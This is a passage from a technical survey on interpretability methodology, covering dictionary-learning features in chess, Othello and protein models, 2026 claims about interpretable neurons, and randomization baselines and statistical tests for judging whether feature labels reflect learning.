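A board game has an exact state, so researchers can list in advance what a good feature might represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two eight-layer GPT models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Both models received only the sequence of moves, but earlier work had shown that they represent the board internally.

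The researchers trained dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features on the sixth layer of each model, and on models of the same design with random weights. Their first measure, coverage, takes each board property $g$, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the feature that detects it best:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1(\phi_{i,t},\,g)$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is 1 when feature $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum activation. The second measure, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to find features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision. The score is the F1 for predicting the contents of the board in 1,000 other games from those features alone.

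| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network's coverage shows how much of the score comes from the search itself. With 8,192 features and ten thresholds, the search picks the best of about 82,000 candidate detectors for each property, and some will match by luck. Othello's baseline may be higher because its properties are more common, since a disc of a given colour is on a given square far more often than a white bishop is on f3.

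These results are for the positions of pieces. For other properties of a chess position, the difference between the networks varied a great deal.

| Chess property | Coverage, random network | Coverage, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move has a queen | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The player to move could give check | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| The player to move may still castle | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| There is a pin | 0.25 | 0.33 |
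| The player to move has a fork | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| The player to move is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the random network's high scores to correlations with the move number or with notation such as "0-0", which records castling. Base rates may also contribute. If a property holds in a fraction $\pi$ of positions, a feature that always fires has an F1 score of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. If players still have their queen in 87% of positions, such a feature would score 0.93.

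The trained network's score of 1.00 for check, against 0.13 for the random one, shows that it uses context, but does not necessarily show that it represents the board. Chess notation puts a "+" after a move that gives check. The researchers took activations only at the full stop before White's move, as in "Bxc3+ 8.", where the "+" is a few characters back. The trained network carries that information forward to the full stop, and the random one mostly doesn't. En passant is better evidence of a board representation, because the notation doesn't mark when such a capture is available.

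Measuring only at full stops also removes the random network's main advantage. The current character is the same at every test position, so features that detect it are useless. In the Pythia experiments, random networks scored well largely because of such features.

Karvonen and colleagues removed another shortcut by not scoring pieces on their starting squares. Under this rule, a dictionary for the trained chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. When they counted starting squares, the score was 0.52, because early in a game the position in the transcript is enough to guess where most pieces are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) did not identify an equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks it covers.

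### Proteins

The protein study is the closest parallel to the experiments on text. ESM-2 is a family of language models that treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids and learn to predict hidden ones. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained dictionaries of 10,240 features on each of the six layers of the 8-million-parameter version. As a baseline, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and biases, then trained new dictionaries on the shuffled model. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled their transformer's weight matrices in the same way.

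Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated by experts, including binding sites, structural patterns and functional regions. Recall is ordinarily calculated per amino acid, which would penalize features that fire on only a small part of a region. One feature fires on just two positions in a region hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall would be 0.011 even though it finds every such region in the test set. They therefore calculated precision per amino acid but recall per region, which gives this feature a recall of 1. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

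| Units | Matching units in the best layer | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features, trained network | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons, trained network | 46 | 15 |
| Dictionary features, shuffled network | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou tried six training settings per layer for the shuffled network and twenty for the trained one. That favours the trained network slightly, but could hardly explain a difference between zero and thousands.

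The shuffled network's dictionaries still had hundreds of features that responded strongly to one type of amino acid. These features are the protein equivalent of those for "file" and "vegetables", and they are easy to describe. They did not count as matches because the list of biological concepts used for comparison did not include individual amino acids such as leucine and glycine.

### Fixed concepts or different data

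This suggests why fixed concepts can separate trained from untrained networks where free-text labels do not. An explainer can give any description that fits, so a unit needs only some regularity to score well. With a fixed list, the unit has to match a concept that researchers chose beforehand, and they can leave out concepts that are obvious from a single token.

However, a fixed list misses features nobody anticipated. Fewer than 20% of the features in the trained protein model matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features and predict how strongly each would fire on new proteins. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real values. But the accuracy of a feature's description correlated only weakly (0.11) with its Swiss-Prot score, so accurately described features were hardly more likely than others to match a known concept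 well.

The data could also explain the difference. Proteins are built from 20 standard amino acids, and a chess transcript uses a few dozen characters. One amino acid carries at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, compared with 15.6 bits for a token from a vocabulary of 50,000. An English token is often a whole word, so a network that merely passes tokens along gives a dictionary thousands of units that already look meaningful. A single amino acid or chess character carries little information about the protein's function or the state of the game. If this is the main reason, free-text labels might also separate trained from random networks on proteins and chess.

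The chess results give some support to the first explanation. The games, the dictionaries and the metric were the same for every property, yet the gap between the networks was 0.03 for having a queen and 0.84 for en passant. Differences in how easily each property can be guessed from the text can explain this, but the sparsity of the data can't. The earlier comparison of LSTMs gives similar support for language, because untrained networks were better for identifying words and trained ones for grammatical tagging.

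A direct test would score free-text labels for the amino-acid features of the shuffled protein network. It would need a different score from Simon and Zou's, which is based on predicting each protein's strongest activation. An amino acid that makes up 5% of residues is almost certain to occur in a protein of 300 residues, so a feature for it would fire in nearly every protein. Even a perfect label would give little basis for predicting which proteins activate it most. Fuzzing individual amino acids would be closer to the experiments on text.

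### The claims of 2026 about neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in modern models. Cammarata contrasts this estimate with the figure of under 2% from OpenAI's 2023 project.

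Cammarata's colleagues followed with a technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

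These headline figures have no matching figures for an untrained network. Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions, which keep the trained network and change only the axes, as the rotation of AlexNet does. Such baselines can show that neurons are better units than other directions in the same network, but not how well the same descriptions would score if the network had learned nothing.

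The answer for the 95% figure might depend on how strongly a neuron has to fire to count as active. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In the imaginary untrained layer from earlier, 3% of the vocabulary is 1,500 unrelated tokens, far too many for a concise description. But if only the ten strongest tokens counted, a description could list them, and the judge would do very well against random text.

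Shone and Dunlap's figure needs a baseline for a different reason. A neuron that adds no recognizable concept can't add two, so the rate could also be very low in a random network. Their result is informative only with evidence that the neurons add recognizable concepts. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron fires doesn't include the name.

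A reply to the Goodfire studies, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), did replace one learned part of a network with something simpler. Some of the neurons that look most selective are in mixture-of-experts models, where a trained router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. The reply grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. In two such models, the neurons then looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting similar tokens together. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of block depends much less on the token itself.

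## What follows when the score does not fall

High label scores on untrained networks have led researchers to question what the scores measure. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An untrained network has learned nothing.
2. A good measure of learned features should therefore be low for an untrained network.
3. Label scores are often high for untrained networks.
4. So label scores do not measure learned features.

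The Pythia experiments support the claim that the scores are often high. However, Heap and colleagues note that random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and random versions narrowed in larger models. The other two premises need more care.

### What an untrained network contains

An untrained network has learned nothing only if all its weights are random. Some of the Pythia networks kept their trained embedding tables, which can contain a surprising amount of information. Meloux and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's embeddings of their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the fraction of variance that the probe explains) of about 0.45.

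A fully random network still has an architecture, so it isn't blank either. A workshop paper by Adebayo's group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), suggests that the architecture matters most in the lower layers. Heap and colleagues accept that a random language model arguably performs a simple computation, passing on the sparse structure of its input, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation faithfully.

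The argument still works if it assumes only that training did not shape the network's layers. Whatever a label describes must then come from somewhere else, such as the text, the embeddings or the architecture.

### Accurate labels for untrained features

In layer 4 of Pythia-6.9B at step 0, one feature fires most strongly on the word "papers". Its top excerpts are about abrasive papers, proofreading and the documents a driver needs. The label begins with the word "papers", followed by a note that it often refers to written documents. The note is unnecessary, but the main part of the label is true, and a judge could use it to predict where the feature fires.

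The most serious objection to the argument is that a feature in an untrained network can have an accurate label. If the score were low for such a feature, it would be a worse measure of the label's accuracy. The score should be low for an untrained network only if it is meant to measure learning.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a similar objection to randomization tests for image classifiers. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network's saliency map should highlight it, and a random network's may too. The maps then agree because both are correct, so their agreement does not show a flaw in the method.

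Researchers have used label scores to support claims about learning. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, earlier work treated high values on four measures, including label scores, as evidence that autoencoders learn a model's true features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random dictionary features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable. This supports the claim that features are easier to describe than neurons, but it doesn't show that training produced the features. In the one-layer transformer, even the shuffled network's features had a higher median score than the trained network's neurons.

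Adebayo and colleagues judged a method by what its task requires. By that standard, label scores are acceptable for checking whether a description helps someone find text that activates a unit, but they are not enough to show that a model has learned a concept.

A high score can be weak evidence of learning. Suppose 80% of a trained network's features score above 0.8, compared with 76% of a random network's. If a feature is equally likely to come from either network, a score above 0.8 raises the probability that it came from the trained one from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.76), or about 51%.

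The conclusion is therefore only about the evidence for the features. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in untrained ones. A bad label also doesn't show that a feature is useless. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

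### The dead salmon and the random BERT

Meloux and colleagues relate the problem to a wider one in statistics. In the 2009 salmon study behind their title, the analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some seemed to respond to the photographs.

To produce the same kind of result in a language model, Meloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialized BERT. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence, split each layer's activations into principal components (the directions in which the data vary most), and correlated every component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05.

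With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 reaches that threshold. If researchers tested 600 components with no real relation to sentiment, they would expect about 30 to pass. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, known as a Bonferroni correction, would raise the required correlation to about 0.23, and hardly any would pass.

A correction would not remove the other result, that a simple probe trained on the same random network predicted sentiment better than chance. Reviews contain words such as "awful", and random layers keep different words distinct, so a probe can use them to predict sentiment. The layers contain this information even though the network did not learn to extract it.

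Meloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail. The examples in the last column apply them to labels.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, random seed or settings | Another sample of 100 features has a different average score |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | No short phrase covers everything that activates a polysemantic neuron |
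| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't", random negatives cannot separate "the word stop" from "stop after don't" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not what the claim is about | Researchers treat an accurate label for "papers" as evidence of learning |

High scores on random networks are mainly a problem of mismatch, which comparison with a random network exposes. Meloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deeper problem, because neither more data nor better error bars will resolve it. Vague labels make it worse. Huang and colleagues found that over 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels contained "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

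Estimation error affects the features themselves as well as their scores. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder's dictionary if that dictionary had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but one distinct group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features had lower detection scores, and 39% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. A high score for a feature's label in one dictionary can't show whether a second training run would find the same feature.

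### A test against many random networks

A comparison with one random network leaves open how much random networks differ from each other. Meloux and colleagues propose randomizing the network many times, applying the same method to each version, and counting how many score at least as high as the trained network. If $k$ of $N$ random networks do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

The extra 1 in both places counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the $N + 1$ ranks, so its chance of coming first would be $1/(N+1)$.

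| Random networks | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

Researchers need at least 19 random networks to reach $p = 0.05$, and with 19, the trained network must score higher than all of them. If two of the 19 score at least as high, $p$ is 3/20, or 0.15.

Bricken and colleagues used only one shuffled network, so even a huge difference in favour of the trained network would have given a p-value of 0.5. Scoring hundreds of features from the same two networks doesn't help, because it makes the averages for those networks more precise without showing how another shuffled network would score. Large random networks may be so similar that a few are enough in practice. Researchers could check this on a small model.

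Meloux and colleagues say that such tests need not take much computing, because many methods require no retraining. Dictionary features are an exception, since every random network needs its own autoencoders. The Pythia-6.9B experiments took about 70 hours of computing per version of the model, and at that rate 19 random networks would take 1,330 hours. Testing eight layers separately with a Bonferroni correction would require 159 random networks and more than 11,000 hours. Nineteen random versions of each of the four smaller models would take only about 320 hours in total.

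A test that reinitializes all the weights limits how often dead-salmon artefacts occur. With a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty would still pass, so Meloux and colleagues' claim that no such artefacts can remain is not strictly true.

### Chance, random networks and the size of a difference

A result can be far better than chance and still no better than the result from a random network. Meloux and colleagues showed this by training probes on two models and comparing each model with 100 randomized versions of it.

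| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, with the highest accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Locations of places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even for the embeddings | Final layers significantly better |

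They caution that the other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it. Comparing with guessing measures all of this information, but comparing with random networks measures only what training added.

The geography probe shows that a statistically significant difference can still be small. When Meloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomized the layers, R² fell from about 0.45 to 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. But the random networks' scores varied so little that this difference was about 25 times their standard deviation (its Z-score).

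One useful measure is how much of a score's advantage over chance disappears when the weights are random. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested a method that looks for features directly in a transformer's dimensions, without an autoencoder. The method's score is 0.5 at chance.

| Model | Trained | Random | Share of the advantage over chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 36% |
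| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 52% |

Unlike the label scores for Pythia, this score clearly fell in the random models, but they kept a third to a half of the trained models' advantage over chance. The study attributes what remained to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. It used one random version of each model, so it can't show how much the random scores vary.

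Label scores also vary from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same Gemma dictionary five times with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. A gap of 0.02 between a trained and a random network would exceed that threshold, but it would be much smaller than the 0.34 by which the average score exceeds chance.

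The opposite mistake is to treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as no difference. If two Pythia networks have the same average score over 100 features each, researchers can rule out a true difference of more than about 0.03 at the 95% level, but not a smaller one.

### Comparing features with similar token entropy

Trained and random networks yield different mixtures of features, so comparing features with similar token entropy can change the test's result. This table shows invented numbers for one trained network and 19 random ones.

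| Token entropy | Trained network: share, average score | Random networks: share, average score | Random networks at or above the trained score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40%, 0.92 | 85%, 0.93 | 12 of 19 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 30%, 0.80 | 12%, 0.68 | 0 of 19 | 0.05 |
| High | 30%, 0.80 | 3%, 0.55 | 0 of 19 | 0.05 |
| All features | 0.85 | 0.89 | 19 of 19 | 1.00 |

Every random network scores higher than the trained one over all features, but lower among features that fire on a variety of tokens. Correcting for testing three groups would require a p-value of at most 0.0167 and at least 59 random networks.

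Comparing scores within groups also misses one effect of training, which is to increase the share of features with high entropy. Researchers should therefore report the shares along with the scores. Features such as the one for "stop" after "don't" remain in the low-entropy group, where the test shows no difference.

Sometimes a group is empty. The random versions of Pythia-6.9B, for example, had no published features with an entropy above 0.4. One solution is to count the features that exceed a threshold for entropy and another for AUROC, as four of the trained network's 16 features did and none of the 48 random ones. If the four were equally likely to be any of the 64 features, the probability that all of them would come from the trained network is

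$$\frac{16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13}{64 \times 63 \times 62 \times 61} \approx 0.003$$

That is strong evidence of a difference between these particular networks. But there were only three random networks, so the test that treats each network as one observation cannot give a p-value below 0.25. Researchers would also have to choose the two thresholds before looking at the data.

### Choosing what to randomize

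The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. Meloux and colleagues list several ways to randomize a network and recommend that researchers report which one they used. The table lists some of these methods, and others from the studies of dictionary features, with the claims each can test.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The labels depend on the text | Fresh noise in place of each token |
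| Training produced the features | The model at step 0, or with all weights resampled |
| The arrangement of the weights matters as well as their values | Shuffled weights |
| The layers add something to the embeddings | Random layers with trained embeddings |
| A particular block matters | Only that block randomized |
| The later part of training matters | An earlier checkpoint |

The geography probe shows why it matters whether the embeddings are randomized. If Meloux and colleagues had randomized them too, the random networks would presumably have contained almost no geography, and the trained layers would have been credited with information that was already in the embeddings. But keeping the embeddings would be wrong for a claim about training as a whole, because they are also learned during training.

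More randomness doesn't make a test stricter. A trained network easily beats the fresh-noise control, but so do random networks with consistent embeddings.

A stronger baseline can change a result substantially, as Kantamneni and colleagues found when they compared classifiers built from dictionary features with classifiers built from raw activations. The dictionary classifiers did better on 19.6% of datasets when they could combine information from all the tokens in a text but the raw-activation classifiers received only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation classifiers could combine tokens too.

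### Objections to randomization tests

The randomization tests for saliency maps drew several published criticisms, some of which apply to label scores. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied to the workshop paper on random weights by examining integrated gradients for images of handwritten digits, where nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black reference image, the method assigns zero to black pixels whatever the network's weights. These shared zeros greatly increase the rank correlation between two maps. Two otherwise unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation of more than 0.8 if half of their entries are replaced with zeros in the same positions.

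When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between trained and random maps fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation arose because integrated gradients multiplies its result by the brightness of each pixel, and two random maps multiplied by the same image have a correlation of about 0.42.

Single-token features have a similar effect on label scores. They come from the input, occur in both the trained and untrained networks, and dominate the average score. Grouping features by entropy separates them from the rest, much like leaving out the black pixels. The parallel isn't exact, because single-token features in a trained network are real units that may affect its output, and a complete description of the network should include them.

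Yona and Greenfeld changed the task instead of the measure. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one picture determined the correct answer, so the correct saliency map differed from the one a random network would produce. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

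The equivalent for text is to choose examples in which the current word doesn't reveal whether the feature is active. Researchers could test a feature for "stop" only on passages that contain "stop", so a label would have to describe the context to score well. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when they measured chess features only at full stops.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using randomization tests to rank methods. They prove that a standard measure of similarity between two maps can be very low when the maps are unrelated noise, so a noisy method can seem highly sensitive to the weights. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomization test but better on a test that blurred the pixels each method marked as important and measured the effect on the classifier. Binder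 and colleagues accept randomization as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect an explanation.

The same caution applies to label scores. Token entropy, which uses no labels, is enough to separate the later layers of trained and random Pythia networks. A researcher who ranked metrics by how far they fell on random networks might therefore choose one that doesn't measure label accuracy.

Binder and colleagues also point out that skip connections carry information past randomized layers. When they randomized one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier, the outputs stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also stay partly the same. Skip connections also carry tokens through random transformers, so some of their features should resemble those of trained transformers. Binder and colleagues' argument that trained lower layers still determine which parts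 of an image matter doesn't apply when all the layers are random.

### What a causal claim requires

A higher score on a trained network than on a random one shows that training affected the score, but not that the network uses a unit for what its label describes. Huang and colleagues tested whether the network does so, using neuron labels written by GPT-4, by changing the neurons and checking the network's output.

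In a simple example of their method, GPT-2 XL receives "The year after 2023 is" and predicts 2024. The researchers then rerun the prompt, replacing one neuron's activation with its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, as labeled, the model should now predict 2001. If it still predicts 2024, changing that neuron wasn't enough to change the year. The score is the fraction of prompt pairs for which the output changes as expected.

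Huang and colleagues applied this to groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which covered about 80,000 labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. For each task, they compared three ways of choosing which neurons to replace:

- the neurons with the best-scoring labels for the concept;
- neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens, regardless of their labels;
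- random neurons.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels did not identify them. On most of the tasks, someone who used the labels to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by choosing at random.

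Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer. A single neuron could still carry a concept, because a network may have several routes to the same output. In a small example from Meloux and colleagues, two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When $X$ is 1, changing $A$ to 0 has no effect on the output because $B$ is still 1, even though $A$ carried the value of $X$. Changing both units to 0 changes the output to 0.

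An untrained network can't pass the test that Huang and colleagues used, because they chose tasks that the model already performs correctly. A better baseline is a set of random units in the same trained network. The method must also limit how freely researchers can search for a match, since Sutter and colleagues got perfect causal scores from random language models by using maps that were flexible enough.

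The units being compared should also fire about equally often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one when measuring the effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing the stable features still did much more damage. This experiment measures how much the features matter, but to test a label, researchers must also use it to predict how the output will change.
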